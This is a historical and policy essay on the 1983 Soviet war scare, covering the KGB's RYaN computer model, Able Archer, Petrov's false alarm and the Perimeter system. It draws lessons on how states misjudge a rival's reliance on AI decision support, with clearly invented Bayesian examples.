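Most of these things also happen in peacetime, so they are weak evidence of an attack. A sign is informative only if it is much more likely before an attack than at other times. Suppose a blood drive always takes place in the fortnight before an attack, but also in nine out of ten ordinary fortnights. Seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so odds of one in ten thousand would hardly change. An analyst who ticks signs off a list without asking how often they occur in peacetime will count the blood drive as a warning.

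Officers in the KGB's London station knew their reports were poor. None of those who handled political reporting for RYaN believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information even when their officers doubted it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) adds that officers expected rewards for finding evidence and penalties for failing to find it.

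In March 1984 the chief of the KGB's London station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. His staff had taken the story from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports customarily left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell that the story had come from a newspaper. That same month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local appeal for blood donors, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

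The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. Its best examples come from a single station, London, and date from the spring of 1984, months after the most dangerous moment of the scare in November 1983. They show how the system could mislead headquarters, but not how far it had done so by that November. The London station also often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders.

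### The model and its thresholds

The computer model was broader than the officers' lists and estimated the overall strength of the Soviet Union relative to the United States. The Board relied partly on sources whose identities remain secret, and qualified many of its details with "reportedly". The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. It developed one in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The database held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

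The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning, as the Board describes it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's reading by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly censored passage refers to a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below that line. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had drawn up plans based on the score, or that anyone had connected the model to military operations. The model could not launch anything, and it was separate from Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if the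 leaders were dead.

The score was a ratio, so it could fall without any hostile act. If a good harvest or better factories had raised American power by an eighth while Soviet power stood still, a score of 45 would have fallen to 40. KGB analysts treated a low score as a warning because they assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. They made this assumption before entering any data, and no score from the model could have tested it.

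Miles gives a very different account of RYaN, based on East German, Czechoslovak and other archives. He calls it a research and development project that was still unfinished in 1983. Its planners wanted computers that could analyse large amounts of intelligence at once, and were still arguing about what to include. A month before NATO's November exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The planners did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

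The two accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same machine, because a model with 40,000 elements that had sent monthly reports to the Politburo for years would not still have lacked its first 292. They may describe different parts of RYaN. The Board's model measured long-term strength, while the project in Miles's documents was meant to detect the final preparations for an attack. The KGB could have had a working index of national power and an unfinished warning system at the same time. Neither source confirms this, and settling it would require documents from the KGB itself.

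### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a different machine, the Soviet satellite system Oko, falsely indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Oko had been in service for about a year. If the warning had been real, Soviet leaders would have had at most 25 minutes to respond. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that the warning was false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement.

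Miles treats this as evidence against the war scare. He argues that if Soviet commanders had been expecting an attack, they would have been inclined to believe the satellites and would have challenged Petrov. Their quick agreement does suggest that they were not primed to fire. But it was one decision on one night, and the officers may have expected an attack and still distrusted a new system. The case is firmer evidence about reliance on automated warning. Soviet officers had a costly automated system, and in this instance a person overruled it without waiting for permission.

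American warning systems failed too. In November 1979 an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), citing the memoirs of a former aide, Robert Gates, recounts that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling the president, and the alarm proved false.

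### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It concluded Autumn Forge, a months-long series of exercises that included airlifting 19,000 American troops to Europe. In the fictional scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO answered with limited nuclear strikes, and when those failed it launched an all-out attack.

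Soviet intelligence had watched earlier versions of the exercise, but the 1983 version had some new features. NATO tested new release procedures, and the script moved its forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier scripts had kept them on general alert throughout. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. NATO had announced the exercise in advance, but notification alone did not prevent suspicion.

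According to the Board's reconstruction, the Soviet reaction was much larger than usual. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Between 4 and 10 November, Soviet air forces suspended other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Some aircraft stood at thirty minutes' readiness around the clock, and crews had priority targets. According to the National Security Archive, a later release shows that intercepted signals from the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland indicated preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

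On 8 or 9 November the KGB cabled its stations in Western Europe about an alert at American bases. Gordievsky later said the cable suggested that a countdown to nuclear war might have begun. The Foreign Policy Research Institute explains that the bases had tightened security because a bomb had recently destroyed a Marine barracks in Beirut. Moscow recognised that possibility but still told its officers to look for signs of an attack. In October, Soviet analysts had also noticed a surge in coded messages between London and Washington. They couldn't read the messages and suspected that the two governments were planning an attack. The British were in fact complaining that the Americans had invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, without telling them first.

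Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, saw that Soviet air units had gone on alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness. He did not know how worried Moscow might be, and the full extent of the Soviet alert became known only two weeks after the exercise. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Better information about Soviet aircraft alone might have led to a worse decision, since a cautious officer who learned that the Soviets were readying nuclear weapons could easily have recommended matching the alert. Soviet intelligence would then have seen real American preparations in the middle of a nuclear exercise.

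In January 1989 Perroots, by then a lieutenant general retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described the exercise's context as "relatively benign" but asked what might have happened if his side had begun to ready its forces as a precaution (*End of Tour Report Addendum*, 1989). In its reply the CIA admitted the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in its official history in 2021 but later removed it and related records. The National Security Archive republished the deleted records in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025).

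Reagan's part is less certain. Miles cites an interview with Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, as evidence that the White House kept Reagan and other leaders out of the exercise to reassure Moscow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that this almost certainly kept Soviet fears from growing. But McFarlane told the Board that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer, so it is hard to be sure whether anyone kept the leaders out for that reason.

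### How Washington read Moscow

American analysts had good reasons to doubt that Soviet alarm was real. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the new missiles reaching Europe, and frightening the European public was one way to do it. When the British shared a worried assessment in March 1984, some American officials suspected that London just wanted Reagan to soften his language. A State Department official later told the Board that his briefing on the subject was meant to "discourage the British".

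In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The State Department's *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* also records this wording. The analysts mainly argued that a government expecting an attack would have put all its forces on alert, whereas Moscow had alerted only selected air units in November.

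The Board found this reasoning weak. The analysts had not specified what defensive preparations they would expect from a government that feared an attack but also feared provoking one. Such a government might do roughly what Moscow did, quietly readying some units and keeping the rest still. The analysts also seem to have assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. They admitted knowing too little about how Soviet leaders thought, but claimed to be confident about what those leaders believed.

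In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum that leaned the other way. His warning staff had listed Soviet measures such as keeping army trucks away from the harvest, extending soldiers' service and converting tractor plants to make tanks. Casey pointed out that these steps hurt the Soviet economy and annoyed the troops. "None of these are trivial costs," he wrote, and he thought this made the Soviet fear more believable. He was applying the logic of costly signals to acts that Moscow had mostly not meant as signals. That logic is limited here because a government preparing to attack would have accepted the same burdens.

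Reagan found the list "really scary". McFarlane had trouble believing that the Soviets could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was treating his knowledge of American intentions as evidence about Soviet beliefs, a mistake that Jervis described in people who think their own intentions are obvious to others. In August the agencies repeated their May judgement in almost the same words.

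According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, American forces had been secretly probing Soviet air and sea borders, and the officials who assessed Soviet behaviour did not know about it. They therefore saw Soviet reactions without knowing what had prompted them.

Gordievsky defected in July 1985 and gave the British a full account with documents. Information about the computer model reached American intelligence in 1987. An annex to a 1988 estimate accepted that the Soviet concern had been real, but very few officials were allowed to read it. The Board took up the matter after Perroots complained. It examined hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people, and in February 1990 it concluded that the agencies had understated the danger to the president.

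The Board mainly criticised the analysts' method. It thought they should have set out several explanations, such as propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin and real fear, then given each a rough probability and estimated the harm if Washington wrongly rejected it. The Board offered no formula, but its idea can be written as one. Let *p* be the probability that the fear is real, *D* the harm from wrongly dismissing it, and *C* the harm from wrongly believing it. Acting as if the fear is real does less expected harm whenever *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. An analyst who put *p* at only 20 percent, but thought *D* ten times as large as *C*, would compare 2*C* with 0.8*C* and advise caution. In their 1984 estimates, the analysts could have judged propaganda the most likely explanation and still warned the president against provocative exercises.

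### What historians dispute

Miles rejects the Board's view of Soviet beliefs and thinks the May 1984 estimate was right. He found that East German officers knew the script of Able Archer beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no sign of war preparations. The Soviet General Staff monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise an order to fire.

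The historian Mark Kramer notes that the Politburo discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended. On 24 November it decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov was gravely ill by then, but his illness does not explain why the Politburo did not discuss the exercise, because it had held an emergency meeting without him after the Korean airliner was shot down. Kramer suspects that Gordievsky saw cables passing on unfounded rumours and mistook the rumours for the fears of Soviet leaders.

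The National Security Archive relies on other Soviet texts. The KGB's order of February 1983 warned that an attack might be disguised as manoeuvres. A week after Able Archer, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from real preparations, and a confidential military journal repeated the point in February 1984. The Archive concludes that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared a first strike to varying degrees, but concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

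Both sides cite several of the same witnesses. General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces told the Archive that his unit went on combat alert during the exercise, but he told another interviewer that Soviet commanders knew NATO was not planning a real strike. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Soviet leaders did not expect a sudden attack, but that Andropov was probably an exception. Andropov told the East German security minister in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Miles interprets the remark as reassuring, while the Archive interprets it as ominous.

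Some witnesses say they had never heard of Able Archer, but that is poor evidence that nobody worried. Jones, who edited many of the Archive's documents, notes that Soviet analysts called the whole series Autumn Forge, and that the name of its final part, Able Archer, became famous only in 1988. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but he did remember Autumn Forge as one of the most dangerous exercises.

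The two sides are largely arguing about different claims. Miles and Kramer deny that Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983 or considered striking first, and their evidence on that narrower claim is better. Politburo members who believed that missiles might be coming are unlikely to have spent their next meeting on the Supreme Soviet. The Board and the Archive argue that Soviet fear of an eventual first strike was sincere and that the military took unusual and risky precautions. Miles's documents do not refute that, and he agrees that Soviet officials were alert to danger.

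Miles argues that the Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, and that frightened commanders would not have done this. But the Board reports that flights were suspended until 10 November and says only that the alert was evidently over by the 11th. If the Board's dates are right, the precautions continued after the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would weaken his argument.

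### Whether the model moved any leader

The Board could not tell how far the computer model influenced the Politburo. It thought that leaders might have trusted the score because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but that is a guess about their temperament. The 1988 intelligence estimate said only that the results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. In their published accounts, neither the Board nor Miles cites a Soviet leader who gave the score as a reason for a decision.

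The timing also counts against a strong effect. By 1984 the model's reading was 45, only five points above the critical line, so leaders who followed the score should have been most afraid then. But from the middle of that year KGB officers in London and Moscow noticed that the demand for RYaN reports was becoming less urgent, and in November the Kremlin agreed to return to arms talks. In January 1985 an officer visiting from London tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow, who dismissed it with "a strong Russian expletive". A single published reading is weak evidence, but the timing suggests that leaders' moods changed for other reasons. The Board mentions the attack that never came, economic trouble, and the deaths or dismissals of the most suspicious men.

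Officials who knew the project often had a low opinion of it. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for missiles and saw no reason to trust Soviet ones more. Unlike the score, the demand for reports had a clear effect on what people did. Stations searched for signs of war because Andropov and his successors at the KGB had ordered them to, and the 1988 estimate traced those orders to political leaders' fears. This evidence suggests that the leaders were already afraid before the computer put a number on the threat.

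### What carries over to modern AI

The assumption built into RYaN would also be a problem for a modern warning system. Soviet experts weighted the factors according to their beliefs about the last war, whereas a machine-learning system learns its weights from data. But no great power has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another, so the system would have no examples to learn from. Its developers would have to choose substitutes, perhaps older wars or invented scenarios, and their choice would reflect what they already believed about the enemy. Users who saw only the resulting probability might not realise that it depended on those beliefs.

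The London reports suggest that a developer should check whether an increase in warning signs in the data reflects greater danger or only a greater effort to find it. Moscow asked for signs of war, received more of them, and could not tell whether the danger or only the search had grown. A program that read British newspapers directly would not invent urgency to please superiors, but it would also lack the officers' knowledge that an appeal for blood donors was ordinary. That knowledge did little good in 1984, because the officers left their doubts out of the cables.

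The Americans did not know about the computer model during the scare, and the agencies that passed documents to Soviet intelligence through double agents may have made matters worse. The FBI told the Board that some of the documents "could be interpreted to imply" plans for a pre-emptive attack. The agencies wanted to deceive Soviet officers about particular programmes or protect an agent's cover, and had no reason to ask how the documents might affect a search for signs of a first strike. A government today knows that its rivals use AI to analyse intelligence, but it may know just as little about which signs a particular system counts.

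The case offers much less evidence about whether a machine's error can start a war. People made RYaN's clearest mistakes, and Petrov caught the only known machine error. The computer model reported monthly and the stations fortnightly, which left time for doubt that a system producing assessments in minutes might not allow. One episode that ended peacefully also cannot show how often similar episodes would. Soviet officials had little faith in their own computers, which probably made RYaN less dangerous. Officers who had seen their software perform well for years might be slower than Petrov to overrule it.

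## Estimating how far a rival relies on AI

American intelligence learned of RYaN's computer model in 1987, eight years after the KGB began running it, and still could not tell how much Soviet leaders trusted its score. A government whose rival uses AI decision support faces the same difficulty. It may know which company wrote the software and how many officers have accounts, but not whether commanders follow, question or ignore its advice. It has to infer reliance from things that are easier to see. The public record does not show how well any government has done this for AI, and the most useful evidence comes from older cases.

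### What an outsider can see

Military doctrine is often the easiest evidence to obtain, because governments publish much of it. In its 2020 statement of nuclear policy, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Taken literally, these texts mean that leaders would fire because of sensor and computer reports, before any warhead had landed. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025) thinks Moscow may have written them to make an attacker less certain. The wording is also consistent with the Soviet procedure, in which leaders meant to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory, and Podvig expects that the real procedure still resembles it.

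Contracts and budgets show what a military wants to buy, but people can change how they use a system after buying it. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes such a change to Oko, the satellite network that produced the false alarm of September 1983. Its designers first planned an automatic channel and a visual one, through which an operator could help evaluate a possible launch. They later removed the operator's channel, arguing that highly qualified experts had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be in the wrong emotional state. Ryabikhin does not date the change, and operators at Petrov's post still looked for visual confirmation in 1983. A foreign analyst who had obtained the early plans would have kept assuming that the system included a human check after the designers had removed it.

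During exercises, foreign observers can follow ships, record radio traffic and see orders leaving a headquarters, but they can't see how the staff arrived at those orders. The staff also know that rivals are watching, and may switch off their best software to conceal it, or they may use it for every decision because they need the practice. An officer who overrules the software in a rehearsal faces few consequences, but in a war the same officer might have to explain to a superior why an attack failed after the software had recommended a different one.

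Official statements are weaker evidence still, since a promise of human control fits almost any degree of reliance.

Speed of response looks more promising because a slow headquarters cannot pretend to be fast, although a fast one can pretend to be slow. But forces can be fast for many reasons. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview conducted for the Pentagon that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). He also said that Soviet forces could still have retaliated in time if the leaders had taken more than ten minutes to decide. An outsider who timed the whole response would have thought it very fast, even though most of that time would have gone to human deliberation.

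Commanders can also respond quickly if they already have permission. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. They did not need advice from software. In a conventional crisis, a fast response might come from a plan that a staff wrote months earlier, from units already on alert, or from a program that drafted the orders in two minutes.

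Combining these signs may not resolve their ambiguity, because they are often not independent. A government that wants to look technologically advanced will praise AI in its doctrine, mention it in speeches, announce contracts and display it in exercises. An analyst who counts these as four separate pieces of evidence overstates the evidence that the government relies on AI, because all four come from the same publicity campaign.

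### Who pays attention to which evidence

Leaders and intelligence services in the same government may also look at different signs. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany's long-term political intentions before the Second World War, and how American officials judged the Soviet Union's during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

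Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they watch for costly actions, such as an invasion or a binding treaty, and the second is that they infer intentions from military strength. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own, is that people notice the evidence that suits their beliefs and their jobs. This explanation, called selective attention, fitted the cases best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the other side's leaders, while intelligence services relied on what they knew how to count, mostly weapons.

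In late 1937 the British Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, thought the German General Staff was unlikely to consider its army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Neville Chamberlain and other ministers meanwhile drew conclusions from Hitler's manner and private assurances. In the American cases, too, a personal meeting could outweigh expert analysis. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled having to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than the analysts did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not.

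Applying the finding to AI is an inference, because Yarhi-Milo did not study judgements about how an adversary makes decisions and all the officials in the three cases served Western democracies. If it holds, an intelligence service will judge reliance by counting data centres, contracts, drones and licensed users, and a president will judge it from a conversation with the rival's leader. The counts measure what a rival could do with AI, whereas reliance depends on how its officers treat the output. The leader may sincerely promise human control without knowing how brigade staff handle a list of targets. The most relevant evidence would be training manuals, reviews of past exercises and records of how often officers overruled the software. Yarhi-Milo expected leaders to neglect such "colorless" material even when it is reliable.

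Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in some American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence of those intentions. An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that a rival trusts its software, interpreting a vague contract to fit that assumption, and then citing the contract as evidence for it.

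### How one assumption can change a decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival relies heavily on AI, meaning that the rival's commanders usually do what the software recommends. In a crisis the state moves some ships, and the rival repositions its missiles within minutes. Assume the chance of such a fast response is 60 percent if the rival relies heavily on AI and 20 percent if it relies lightly.

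To see what the state should now believe, imagine 100 such rivals. Twenty rely heavily on AI, and 12 of them respond quickly. Eighty rely lightly, and 16 of them respond quickly. So 28 rivals respond quickly, of which 12 rely heavily on AI, or about 43 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43

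Suppose the state's own staffs, working with little help from AI, could match that speed only one time in twenty. An analyst prone to mirror imaging assumes that foreign staffs are equally slow and replaces 0.2 with 0.05. On that assumption, 4 of the 80 lightly reliant rivals would respond quickly, along with the same 12 heavily reliant ones. The state's estimate of the chance that its rival relies heavily on AI rises to 12 in 16, or 75 percent.

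The state must then choose between striking first and waiting. Striking first brings a loss of 6 however much the rival relies on AI. Waiting brings no loss if the rival relies lightly on AI, because its leaders will stop to think and the crisis may cool. If the rival relies heavily on AI, waiting brings a loss of 10, because its next attack will come before anyone there reconsiders. If *p* is the probability of heavy reliance, the expected loss from waiting is 10 × *p*, which exceeds 6 when *p* is above 60 percent.

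| Assumed chance that a lightly reliant rival responds this fast | Belief in heavy reliance | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (own staffs are very fast without AI) | 23% | 2.3 | Wait |
| 0.2 (the correct figure in the example) | 43% | 4.3 | Wait |
| 0.05 (own staffs are slow without AI) | 75% | 7.5 | Strike |

The rival does the same thing in every row. The state in the bottom row starts a war because it misjudged how fast foreign officers can work without AI. It accepts a loss of 6 to avoid a danger whose expected loss, on the correct figure, was only 4.3. Mirror imaging can also mislead a state whose own staffs are unusually quick. The state in the top row barely changes its estimate after seeing the response, though it should have more than doubled it.

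The choice depends on whether the assumed chance is above or below 0.1. An intelligence service would struggle to tell whether the true figure for a foreign staff was 0.05 or 0.15, yet the state strikes at one of these values and waits at the other.

The starting belief matters too. A state that began at 35 percent instead of 20 would reach 62 percent with the correct figures, and would strike. Yarhi-Milo found that some officials never revised their initial beliefs. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still believed the Soviet Union was expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev had made substantial sacrifices to reassure the West. Two advisers with very different starting beliefs could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still give a president opposite advice.

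Repeated observations can also mislead a state. If the rival responds quickly a second time, a state that used the correct figures but treated the two responses as independent would raise its belief from 43 to 69 percent and strike. But if the rival was quick the first time because its officers had a plan ready, they would probably be quick again for the same reason, and the second response would provide almost no evidence about AI.

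### Effects of overestimating and underestimating reliance

A state that overestimates its rival's reliance on AI feels pressure to hurry, as in the bottom row of the table. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported on three workshops that the American research organisation RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. It concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe AI can do as on what it can do. Its main example is a system for finding and targeting an enemy's nuclear launchers. Technical obstacles might prevent the system from working, but it would be destabilising as long as the enemy thought it worked.

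The same belief makes the rival's data and command systems attractive targets. When policy officials and researchers at one workshop discussed how to stop an adversary from using AI to track American nuclear forces, they suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supplied the AI instead of the AI itself. Outside the nuclear setting, a state that thinks its rival can't fight without software has the same reason to jam the rival's data links or bomb its servers.

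Such an attack could frighten the rival far more than the attacker intended. Hersman, Younis and colleagues point out in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that many warning and communications systems now serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American infrared satellites warn of nuclear missile launches and also support other military operations. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider acting against American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles would get through. If it did, Washington might conclude that nuclear missiles were coming next.

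Trying to correct a bad estimate can also alarm the rival. The most direct way to learn how its officers use their software would be to break into their network. Hersman and colleagues note that the techniques for spying on a network closely resemble those for attacking it, and that a government that finds an intruder during a crisis could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

A state that underestimates a rival's reliance on AI counts on deliberation that will not happen. Suppose a government sends aircraft close to a rival's coast, expecting the rival's staff to argue all night, and plans to propose talks in the morning. If the rival's commander approves the software's recommended response within ten minutes, the aircraft are under fire before the diplomats have drafted their proposal. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a theoretical article, argues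 more generally that faster systems and shorter decision times leave less room to calm a crisis, and that a state is more likely to miscalculate if it misjudges its adversary's "philosophy of employment", meaning how the adversary intends to use such systems.

A government may also expect someone on the rival's side to catch a machine's mistake, as Petrov did. The designers who removed the operator's visual channel from Oko considered the operator the weak part of the system. An outsider who remembered only Petrov would have overestimated how much say the next watch officer would have.

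Overestimating a rival's reliance on AI can lead a state to strike first out of fear, while underestimating it can lead the state to take risks in the mistaken confidence that the rival will reconsider. A government cannot make itself safe by always assuming heavy reliance, because that would prevent the second error but push it into the first.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system for launching its nuclear missiles, and the United States failed to notice. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair explained the test's purpose nine years later, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system and Americans who confirmed important details.

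The exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad. The General Staff sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district, giving it part of the codes for unlocking the missiles and allowing it to act on its own. The station ordered the launch of a rocket carrying a radio transmitter. When the rocket came within range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to an intercontinental missile there, which took off for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. In a war, several such rockets would have crossed the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting orders directly to missiles whose crews might already be dead.

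The system, called Perimeter, was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American attack had killed the Soviet leadership. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described its steps in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). Officials first had to switch it on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack, the system tried to contact the leaders, and if nobody answered, authority to launch passed to officers in a deep bunker.

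Thompson told Raz (2009), a radio presenter, that nobody had informed George Shultz about Perimeter, who was the American secretary of state when it came into service. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

This ignorance could have affected American plans. Published accounts of Presidential Directive 59, Carter's 1980 guidance on nuclear strategy, suggested that American forces might strike Soviet leaders and command centres early in a war. A planner might have hoped this would prevent an organised reply. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the directive "would have been futile", because Soviet missiles could have launched without the leaders.

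Some facts about Perimeter are well established. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, and Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry dates its introduction to 1986. People who worked on it broadly agree about the command rockets and the need to switch the system on in a crisis. But Ryabikhin has only unconfirmed information that its software uses AI.

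Experts disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. Korobushin said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would have triggered the system, known as the Dead Hand, without "anyone to push a button". Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed such a trigger, told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that senior officials had approved the design but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The trigger "was never realized", Surikov said. A RAND report on inadvertent nuclear conflict still describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that would allow a launch without oversight or real-time orders from national leaders.

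Surikov's account is more convincing. Engineers seldom claim that a successful project failed, and Podvig cites Soviet documents that support Surikov on the main point. According to those documents, officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would activate in a dangerous period after notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support from the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have described the sensors and rockets accurately but left out the officers between them. Hines and colleagues prepared both interview summaries from notes, which may also have lost some detail.

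Even if an officer had to approve the launch, nobody outside knows how much autonomy the operators had, according to Podvig. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, told ABC News that some experts think soldiers drilled to obey would have released the rockets once the sensors gave the signal, while others think they would have hesitated before starting such a war. Even with a complete diagram of Perimeter, an outsider would have had to guess how much its operators relied on it. Outsiders today would also have to guess how much an officer approving targets from an AI system relies on it.

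Korobushin, a Soviet officer, said that American flying command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch orders, and that the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. Hines and colleagues record this claim without confirming it. If he was wrong about the American system, the mistake may have helped to justify Soviet automation.

### Why states hide or exaggerate their use of AI

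Thompson gave Raz several reasons why Moscow kept its doomsday machine secret, even though a secret threat cannot deter an enemy. Soviet officials were so secretive that they did not tell even their own arms negotiators about it. They also feared that the Americans would disable or trick the system if they knew it existed. In Thompson's view, its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, who would feel less need to fire at the first sign of attack if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway.

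The United States, by contrast, disclosed a comparable capability. It kept a command post in the air so that it could retaliate if an attack destroyed Washington, and told the Soviet Union about it to deter such an attack. The two countries may have chosen differently partly because of how much an enemy could do with the knowledge. An aircraft can survive even if the enemy knows that it exists, because its location keeps changing, but an enemy who knows which sensor readings will trigger a system can try to imitate or suppress them. AI decision support has the same weakness. Geist and Lohn report that many experts worried that adversaries might hack an AI adviser, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs.

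Other states want rivals to overestimate their capabilities. In November 2015 Russian television showed a supposedly secret briefing slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that would carry a huge warhead across the ocean largely by itself. Most Western observers concluded that the leak was deliberate. Moscow drew attention to the weapon without having to show that it worked.

Boasting about AI can backfire, though, because a government that does it to make an enemy cautious may instead convince the enemy to act quickly. In the invented example, if the rival's boasts had raised the state's initial belief from 20 to 35 percent, a single quick response from the rival would have led the state to strike first.

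Governments may also understate their reliance on AI to reassure foreigners, satisfy their own rules or avoid blame for a machine's errors. Some misstatements are honest. Commanders who accept nearly every recommendation may believe that they weigh each one, and their defence ministry will repeat what they tell it. A foreign intelligence service could then steal an honest internal report and still underestimate how far the government relies on AI.

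Secrecy can also prevent a cautious state from reassuring its rival. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain to Washington that its launch procedures emphasised retaliation and delay, and doubts that Washington would have believed the explanation. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, many in the West were sceptical.

### When a wrong estimate does no harm

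A mistaken estimate changes what a state does only if the error moves the estimate across the threshold, and many errors don't. In the invented example, a state that puts the chance of heavy reliance at 20 percent and one that puts it at 55 percent both wait, though at least one of them is badly wrong.

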